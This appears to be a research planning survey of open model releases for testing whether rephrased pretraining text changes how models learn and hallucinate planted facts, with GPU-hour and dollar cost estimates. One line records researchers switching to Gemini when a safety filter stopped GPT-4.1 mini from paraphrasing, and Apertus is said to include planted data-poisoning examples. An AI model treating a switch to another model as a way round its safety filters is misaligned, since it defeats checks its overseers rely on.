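Wei and colleagues also tested whether the biographies they had planted were more predictable to the model than others they had held back. The table shows how often the planted biography would be more predictable in a random pair of one planted and one held-back biography, where 50% is chance. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

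| Copies of the planted biography | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 51% | 56% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy had almost no effect at either size, so experiments on monofacts may have little to detect. But when Wei and colleagues planted PopQA questions together with their answers, one copy was enough to raise accuracy in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The smaller corpus and planting the facts in the same form as the test probably both helped.

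### The paraphrase models

Wei and colleagues trained the two paraphrase models, one of each size, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced the repeated copies of the biographies and MMLU questions with paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini and left the other planted text unchanged.

Each biography contained seven details: nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and an identification code. A program checked each paraphrase for all seven, but Wei and colleagues describe no such check for the MMLU questions. When a safety filter stopped GPT-4.1 mini from paraphrasing a question, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead.

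In the easiest test, each model was given an original biography with one detail missing. There were ten candidates for the missing detail, or fifteen for email addresses, and the one that made the text most probable counted as the model's choice, so the model didn't have to write the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies scored 100%, and the one trained on paraphrases scored 89%.

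This gap is only weak evidence of which model had learned more facts, because the first model had trained on the exact text of the test, while the second had trained on the same details only in other words.

When the prompt contained only the person's name, the result reversed, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was more accurate on biographies with many exposures. The prompts still used phrasing from the original biographies, which should have helped the model trained on identical copies. That model's lower score is therefore good evidence that paraphrasing made the details easier to retrieve from a name, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found with models trained only on biographies. But the evidence comes from one run of each kind. The result also depended on the size of the model and the form of the test, since the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model failed when it had to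 write the detail itself.

Both paraphrase models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that models can't generalise from a paraphrased question to the original. The answer format could also explain the scores, because the test requires the model to pick a letter, and models with little training are bad at this. Hubble's standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.9% after 500 billion. The paraphrase models might have learned some answers without being able to match them to letters. Comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers would help settle this without any new training.

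### What the released models could already show

Every Hubble model uses web text as its background corpus, so Hubble doesn't answer the main question. It also measured memorisation, not hallucination or calibration. Its tests record whether the right detail is the most probable candidate or appears in the model's reply, but they don't count false answers separately from replies that give no answer.

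Wei and colleagues noticed that when Hubble models were given only a person's name, they continued with a generic statement instead of the person's identification code. The scoring counts this the same as a wrong code, although only a wrong code is a hallucination.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with the existing models by asking each one about the planted people and about people it never trained on, then sorting the replies into correct, false and neither. They could also compare the probability each model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are right.

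Birth dates, email addresses and identification codes suit this best because Wei and colleagues chose them at random, so a correct reply has to come from the biography. Nationalities and universities are easier to guess. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, accuracy on occupations stayed below 50% even after many exposures, while accuracy on most other details came close to 100%.

PopQA could also be useful, even though its facts are real and a model may already have learned some of them from the web. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned its questions to frequency groups, so this prior knowledge should be about equal across groups.

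This work would show whether paraphrasing planted facts changes the number of false answers from models pretrained on web text. Testing whether that effect depends on the background text also requires models pretrained on rephrased text.

The paraphrase models also have two limits that rescoring can't remove. There is only one model per size, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance in training. And because the program rejected any paraphrase with a missing detail, the models can't be used to study what happens when a generator leaves facts out.

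### Planted text in much larger and differently trained models

The largest models with planted text are the two Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes their training on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. This text included material planted for research on memorisation and data poisoning, with up to 128 exposures. The models rarely reproduced the planted material word for word, even after 128 exposures.

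A variant of the Goldfish training objective was meant to have this effect. It does not train the model to predict certain tokens. In the original Goldfish method, the preceding words determine which tokens to leave out, so identical copies of a passage all have the same gaps. If a gap fell on Melvane Orrisk's birth year, the model would not be trained to predict the year from that passage, however often it appeared. A reworded passage would have gaps in other places. Comparing repeats with rewordings in a model like this could therefore exaggerate the benefit of rewording.

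Apertus would still be useful for checking whether a pattern found in small models appears at 70 billion parameters. But its published planted datasets are book passages, poisoning examples and canaries (strings inserted to test memorisation), not a set of invented facts about people.

Von Arx and Dieudonné provide a more closely matched pair. Their two models have the same 3-billion-parameter architecture, and each trained on about 103 billion tokens, 95% from the web corpus FineWeb and 5% from repeated book excerpts. One model trained on all the text in its original order. For the other, a program cut half of the web documents and all of the book excerpts into three pieces each and moved the middle piece to the end, so the model learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides.

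The program cut each copy of an excerpt in different places, so the second model read the same words in different orders, which is a little like rewording. The two models scored almost the same on eight general benchmarks, so any difference in memorisation probably comes from the arrangement of the text.

Von Arx and Dieudonné gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32. The left-to-right model assigned the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.1% in 3,279 cases, compared with 2,230 for the other model. But after 128 copies, the other model scored higher. It also scored slightly higher on a looser measure of overlap between its continuation and the original, at 0.198 against 0.190.

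Hubble's paraphrase models show a similar split. In both studies, models trained with varied presentation did worse on a test of the original wording and better on a test less tied to that wording. An experiment with only one test could have found either that variation helps or that it hurts, so a comparison of web and rephrased backgrounds should include several tests.

### When the frequency depends on the learning

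In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk take a general approach similar to Hubble's. They ran ten experiments in one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text. The experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. The original OLMo 2 model, which followed the same learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps, serves as a control. The paper also covers models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

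One experiment planted facts about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear next, so that the probability would follow a target. At the end of training, the probability was 0.05 and the target was 0.08. The model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly.

This is a good way to find out how much exposure a model needs, but the resulting counts can't show the effect of exposure. The program added exposures when learning was slow, so a high count may mean that the facts were hard to learn. Similarly, hospital patients who receive the most medicine are often the sickest, so comparing them with other patients could make the medicine look harmful. Assigning the number of exposures at random avoids this problem.

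Another experiment in the same run did use fixed frequencies, planting benchmark questions with their correct answers. The model then scored about 1 percentage point too high on questions planted 4 times and 19 points too high on those planted 144 times.

The release is most useful for pilot experiments. It includes a Python package for planting text while continuing to train OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 3 is a well-documented starting point but doesn't provide a matched pair of models. Researchers could create one by training one copy of an OLMo 3 checkpoint further on web text and another on rephrased text, with the same planted facts in both. This would be quick, but the model would have learned most of its behavior before the training text differed between the copies.

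### Rephrased text without planted facts

The release from Niklaus and colleagues is the best source of matched text. It includes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a small model produced by turning FineWeb documents into tutorials, FAQs, tables and maths problems. The release also contains the text from all of their smaller experiments, and the prompts, code and benchmark scores. The list of released materials doesn't include any trained models.

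That is a pity, because Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models just to measure the effect of new seeds, varying both the starting parameters and the data order. Others could have used those models to measure how much false answers vary by chance.

They also varied the rephrased share of the training text from 10% to 90% and found the best benchmark scores between 60% and 80%, with gains over a web baseline across the whole range. A half-and-half mix is therefore a reasonable choice for the rephrased background, and the exact proportion probably isn't critical.

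The choice of generator needs more care. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems written by Qwen 3 began with the same heading, while 10,000 from SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings. Varied output seemed to help the models trained on it, although SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and only 68% of 1,000 sampled problems had complete solutions. Maths problems are also a poor choice for an experiment about facts, because a generator can write one from a web page while ignoring most of what the page states.

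The corpus behind *It's All Training* and the models trained on it are also public, but the release announcement doesn't list the two matched models trained on web-derived text. Even with them, the two arms of the comparison would use different documents.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC contains both web pages and rewrites, so it could in principle supply the text for both arms. But NVIDIA treated pages differently depending on their quality, so experimenters would have to match each rewrite to its source page and use only pages that had received the same treatment.

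Two other releases compare whole corpora. In *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on eight established datasets, using budgets of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. They released all intermediate checkpoints, logs and training code. DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a similar collection of small models trained on many corpora.

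Neither collection can isolate the effect of rephrasing, because the corpora in each contain different documents. But they could help readers judge the size of a rephrasing effect. For example, if replacing one web corpus with another changes the rate of false answers by 5 percentage points, a 1-point effect from rephrasing is small by comparison.

### What each release provides

| Release | Web-trained model | Rephrased background from the same sources | Planted facts | Random frequencies | Checkpoints | Training text |
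|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) | Yes | No | Passages and test strings | Up to 128 exposures, method of assignment not described in the overview | Yes | Scripts to rebuild it, planted datasets |
| Fill-in-the-middle pair (von Arx and Dieudonné) | Yes | No, same words rearranged | Book excerpts | Groups balanced by predictability, 1 to 128 copies | None listed | Public sources and code |
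| *Train Once, Answer All* | Yes | No | Yes | No, adjusted during training | Yes | Yes |
| SYNTH (*It's All Training*) | Yes, on different documents | No | No | No | SYNTH models | Yes |
| FinePhrase (Niklaus and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but not matched by document | No | No | None listed | Yes |
| open-sci-ref (Nezhurina and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Established datasets |

No release in the table has every feature the test needs. Hubble lacks only the rephrased background text. FinePhrase has text that could fill that gap, but it lacks planted facts and published models. A newer release may already combine these features, so anyone planning the experiment should look for one before training.

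Hubble's materials are also easy to reuse. The planted datasets list how many times each passage appeared. Allegro Lab, which publishes the models, also offers the 500-billion-token web corpus with text matching the planted passages removed. According to its instructions, users can load any published checkpoint by its step number, and the last step is 48,000 for the smaller token budget and 238,500 for the larger. Wei and colleagues also released TokenSmith, a tool for searching and editing tokenized training text.

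### The smallest addition

Two more training runs would complete the basic comparison. Experimenters would take Hubble's 100-billion-token web corpus, pick half of its documents at random and replace each with one rewrite. They would train two 8-billion-parameter models on the result, using Hubble's code and settings. The training data for one model would also include identical copies of the biographies, and the data for the other would include the paraphrases that Wei and colleagues used.

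| Background | Identical copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Existing Hubble model | Existing Hubble model |
| Half web text, half rewrites | New run | New run |

The smaller size would take less compute, but the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model couldn't write answers when given only a name, and counting false answers requires written answers.

Replacing documents with rewrites is simpler than adding rewrites alongside the originals. Both backgrounds draw on the same documents, and nearly all of them appear once in each, so the experiment doesn't need an extra arm that repeats web text. If the rewrites average 80% of the original length, they will fall about 10 billion tokens short, and second rewrites of some documents can fill the gap. Real pipelines also increase how often a model sees the facts they rephrase. This experiment leaves out that effect and tests only whether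 rewording the background changes what a model learns from planted facts.

The experimenters should insert the planted passages at the same points in training as in the existing models. Before adding them, they should search the rewrites for the planted names, since a generator could produce one by accident. They should also avoid using GPT-4.1 mini to generate the background, because it wrote the paraphrased biographies and a shared style could affect the result.

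All four models would then answer the same questions, and false answers would be counted separately. Two new runs would give only one estimate of the interaction, so a surprising result would need to be repeated with new seeds in all four cells, including the two that Hubble already fills.

A smaller pilot could add Hubble's biographies to the text that Niklaus and colleagues released, so it would need no new background text. It would train one model on web text and one on the rephrased mix, each for about 21 billion tokens, with some people's biographies repeated and others' paraphrased. With the same number of copies, each biography would appear almost five times as often per token as in Hubble's smaller corpus, which should make the facts easier to learn. But the models would have only 1.2 billion parameters. If neither model could write the planted details when given a person's name,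 the pilot would show that the models were too small, not that rephrasing makes no difference.

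## How large must the models be, and what would the runs cost?

Models with 1 billion parameters are cheap enough to train many times, but their results could be misleading about the effect of rewording. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues' smaller paraphrase model couldn't write a planted detail when given only a name. An experiment limited to 1-billion-parameter models might show no effect or slight harm from rephrasing the background, even if rephrasing would help a larger model.

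### Which effects depend on size?

Some effects of rephrased text hardly change with model size. Niklaus and colleagues repeated their training with new seeds at four model sizes. Adding rewrites raised the average benchmark score by 4.71 to 5.23 points, so a small model would have been enough to discover that gain.

The choice of generator mattered more for larger trained models. Replacing a 270-million-parameter generator with a 1-billion-parameter one raised the average score by 1.18 points when the trained model had 500 million parameters, and by 2.46 points when it had 6.2 billion. A 12-billion-parameter generator gave the best scores for the two largest trained models, but at 6.2 billion parameters its lead over the 1-billion-parameter generator was only 0.21 points, which could be due to chance.

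Recall of planted facts probably depends more on model size than a benchmark average does. A model can raise its average by getting better at reading supplied passages, but the wording of a fact won't help a model that lacks the capacity to store it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned biographies that were too rare for smaller ones to learn.

Two models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens also differ in how long they train relative to their size. Wei and colleagues estimate that 500 billion tokens is about 22 times the compute-optimal amount (the amount of text that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation) for their 1-billion-parameter model and 3.7 times for their 8-billion-parameter model. At 100 billion tokens, the small model therefore gets more than four times its optimal amount and the large one about three-quarters. If rewording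 helps only the large model, its shorter training relative to its size could be part of the reason.

Two model sizes also can't show whether an effect grows steadily or appears suddenly as models get larger. Adding a set of three arms at 3 billion parameters would help, and the set would take roughly 8,500 hours on the chips that Wei and colleagues used.

### From 8 billion parameters to frontier models

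An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens is very different from a commercial model, even one of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many. In the experiment, a fact planted 256 times appears about once every 390 million tokens. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, those 256 exposures would be about 59 billion tokens apart, and matching the experiment's rate would take 38,400 exposures. The dilution results in Hubble suggest that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 256 exposures to remember the fact equally well, but they don't show how many more.

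The training text would differ too. A result from models trained on half web text and half rewrites from one small generator may not hold for a frontier developer's undisclosed mixture, which might include text rewritten with ten prompts and a much stronger generator.

Post-training could then change the result. Suppose a rephrased background lowers a base model's false answers from 50% to 45%. Tuning both models to decline most unfamiliar questions could nearly close that gap, or widen it if one model is better at detecting which questions are unfamiliar.

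There are still good reasons to expect some results to carry over to larger models. The frequency pattern has appeared in models from about a billion parameters to BLOOM's 176 billion. Kalai and Vempala's bound contains no term for model size, so if the lighthouse families show that hallucination follows the number of sources rather than the number of rewrites, theory gives some reason to expect the same of larger models, provided they are equally well calibrated. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of auxiliary views kept growing up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, which suggests that results from an 8-billion-parameter model would understate the benefit for larger ones.

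The main reason for doubt is that paraphrasing went from slightly harmful to helpful between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and its effect could change again with the next large increase in size. A much larger model might retrieve a fact however it is worded, which would remove the benefit of paraphrasing. It might also remember facts after seeing them once, which would change the miscalibration term in Kalai and Vempala's bound.

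An 8-billion-parameter experiment could therefore provide reasonable evidence about the direction of an effect and its likely cause, but not about the hallucination rate of any commercial model. A null result would generalize least well to larger models, because an effect missing at 8 billion parameters could still appear at 80 billion. Frontier developers could check for effects at larger scales by planting facts in their own training runs, as the Apertus team planted passages in the training text of a 70-billion-parameter model.

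### How many GPU-hours?

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains language models. Wei and colleagues needed 1,130 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chip to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 hours for an 8-billion one. A plan with three arms could use three seeds at the smaller size and one at the larger:

3 × 3 × 1,130 + 3 × 1 × 7,620 = 10,170 + 22,860 = 33,030 A100-hours

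The twelve runs would use about a sixth of the roughly 200,000 GPU hours that the Hubble project used. On that project's cluster of 64 A100s, they would take about three weeks.

A standard approximation offers a check on these figures. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations

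An A100 can perform at most about 310 trillion operations a second (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *$100K or 100 Days*). At that speed, the run would take 4,300 hours. It actually took 7,620, which implies that the chips worked at 56% of their peak speed. That is believable because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 48%, or 56% if N is 1.2 billion parameters, as its published dimensions imply.

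In practice, the new experiment would need more than 33,030 hours. If a run on 500 billion tokens takes five times as long as one on 100 billion, Hubble's 21 released models took about 126,000 of the project's 200,000 hours. The rest presumably went on early experiments, tests and slower set-ups, since Wei and colleagues give timings only for the final hardware and software. With the same proportional overhead, the new experiment would need about 52,000 hours.

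Three seeds are also few, so the table shows what more would cost. The last column gives the smallest detectable difference between two arms, again assuming 1,000 facts per cell and 1 point of training luck.

| Matched sets of three arms | A100-hours, 1 billion parameters | A100-hours, 8 billion parameters | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,170 | 68,580 | 6.6 points |
| 5 | 16,950 | 114,300 | 3.5 points |
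| 8 | 27,120 | 182,880 | 2.4 points |

Eight sets at the larger size would take almost as many computing hours as the whole Hubble project. If the experimenters trained only one set at that size, they would have to use their small models to estimate how much results vary by chance between training runs. Two 8-billion-parameter models would then have to differ by about 6 points for the gap to stand out from that variation.

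The plan puts most of the repeated runs at 1 billion parameters, where rewording may have no effect. In about the same number of hours, 30,480, the experimenters could train only the repeated and rephrased arms at 8 billion parameters, with two seeds each. They would lose the comparison with fresh text, and two pairs would give only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance between training runs. But if a pilot shows that 1-billion-parameter models can't write a planted fact when given only a name, repeating them nine times would waste hours that would be better used on the two larger pairs.

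### The cost of rewriting the text

The rephrased arm needs 50 billion tokens of rewrites. Rephrased runs of both model sizes and all seeds can use the same rewrites, so the experimenters pay for them only once.

Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase at about 33.1 million tokens per hour on an H100, the successor to the A100. At that speed, 50 billion tokens take about 1,500 H100-hours. Their generator had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they sped it up with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and has the model check them together.

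Rephrasing with a large generator could take more H100-hours than all the training. In the same team's comparison, ReWire's 70-billion-parameter generator produced about 1.1 million tokens per H100-hour, so the same 50 billion tokens would take around 45,000 H100-hours. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as long as small ones. To check whether the generator's own knowledge matters, the whole corpus could be rephrased again with one of these, which would add 7,500 to 15,000 H100-hours. Checking a tenth of the text would take less compute but be less sensitive.

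### What would it cost in dollars?

Most published rental prices are for the H100, so the A100-hours need converting to H100-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues timed several models on both chips. On machines with eight chips, an H100 did the work of about 2.25 A100s for a 1-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At those ratios, the twelve training runs would take about 14,000 H100-hours.

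SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a market price of $2.82 per H100-hour, averaged over cloud providers, marketplaces and contract surveys. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a similar price, $2.74, from a separate index of completed rentals in mid-October 2026. On-demand customers usually pay more. The same article gives a median advertised rate of $3.53, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October.

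| Item | H100-hours | At $2.82 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine runs, 1 billion parameters | 4,500 | $12,700 | $20,300 |
| Three runs, 8 billion parameters | 9,500 | $26,900 | $42,900 |
| Rewriting 50 billion tokens | 1,500 | $4,300 | $6,800 |
| Total | 15,500 | $43,900 | $70,000 |

Adding Hubble's overhead to the training cost raises the total to between $67,000 and $107,000. These figures exclude storage, tuning, testing and salaries.

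Renting A100s directly may not save money. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips released from 2020 to 2023. At that price, 33,030 hours would cost about $53,000. The group includes H100s and several other chips as well as A100s, so this is a rough guide.

The provider can affect the cost as much as the chip does. IntuitionLabs checked price lists on 10 October 2026 and found that an H100 cost $3.99 an hour from Lambda and Runpod, and $5.97 an hour in prepaid blocks from Amazon. The twelve runs and the rewriting would cost about $93,000 at Amazon's price.

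Prices have also been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put H100 rents 35% above their level at the start of the year. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had in January. A grant budgeted in dollars could be too small by the time the money arrives, so researchers should also state their needs in GPU-hours.

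### Could a university group afford it?

Few academic researchers could run the full plan on the hardware they have. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and only 17% reported pretraining experiments with models under 1 billion parameters.

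At Hubble's training speed, one 1-billion-parameter run would take about 12 days on four A100s, which is feasible for the better-equipped survey respondents. One 8-billion-parameter run would take about 40 days on eight A100s, and all twelve runs would take almost six months. The survey is small, the researchers recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, and university hardware may have improved since 2024.

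Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model trained on 300 billion tokens, in 18 days. That is about half the GPU-hours per token that Hubble used. By the six-operations rule, the chips would have to run at roughly 90% of their peak. They timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied, so their estimate leaves out the interruptions of a long run. Hubble's hours come from complete runs, so they are a safer basis for a budget.

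Buying hardware may suit a group that can wait. In 2024, a machine with two H100s cost about $60,000, which is within the price range for renting the GPU hours. The machine would need around eleven months to finish the planned runs, but the group would own it afterwards. Khandelwal and colleagues make a similar comparison for a machine with eight A100s, which cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

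### Cheaper substitutes

Experimenters could save most of the training compute by starting every arm from the same finished model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens takes about 760 A100-hours, so three arms with three seeds each would need about 6,900 A100-hours. The planted facts would appear only in the new text, so experimenters would know exactly how often each one appeared in training.

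But a short period of training on rephrased text may not change what the starting model learned from web text. A low learning rate, which moves the parameters only slightly at each step, could also hide an effect. Lee and colleagues found that the advantage of auxiliary views grew as they raised the rate. Copies of one model also share the chance effects of its original training, so the differences between their seeds will understate the uncertainty in the results.

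Splitting the runs earlier would preserve more of the treatment but save less money. Three arms would cost as much as two full runs if they shared the first half of training, and as much as 2.6 if they shared only the first fifth.

Putting several experiments in one run saves more compute without shortening the treatment, and the budget already relies on it. Giving each of the three forms of planted fact its own runs would triple the training compute to about 99,000 A100-hours. Sharing runs works only if the planted facts don't affect one another, which Wei and colleagues checked only with 1-billion-parameter models. The same check would take about 3,400 A100-hours at that size and 23,000 at 8 billion parameters, and the larger figure is as much as the three large runs take. But sharing runs can't reduce the number of arms, because each model has only one background.

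Using the released FinePhrase text instead of generating new rewrites would save only a tenth of the H100-hours. The experimenters would lose control over the prompts and the generator, and would have to trace each rewrite to its source document. Generating new rewrites therefore seems worthwhile.

Reusing released models saves much more. Adding two 8-billion-parameter runs with a half-rephrased background to Hubble's existing pair would take 15,240 A100-hours. Including the rewriting, this would cost about $22,000 at the market price or $35,000 at Nebius's. It would give a single estimate of the interaction, at the model size where it is most likely to appear.

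The pilot would cost far less because it uses 1.2-billion-parameter models and text that Niklaus and colleagues have already released. A pair of runs, each on 21 billion tokens, would take fewer than 500 A100-hours in total, or about $600 of H100 time. Ten pairs with new seeds would cost about $6,000 and show how much learning varies from run to run. We could then use that variation to work out how many of the expensive runs the full experiment needs.
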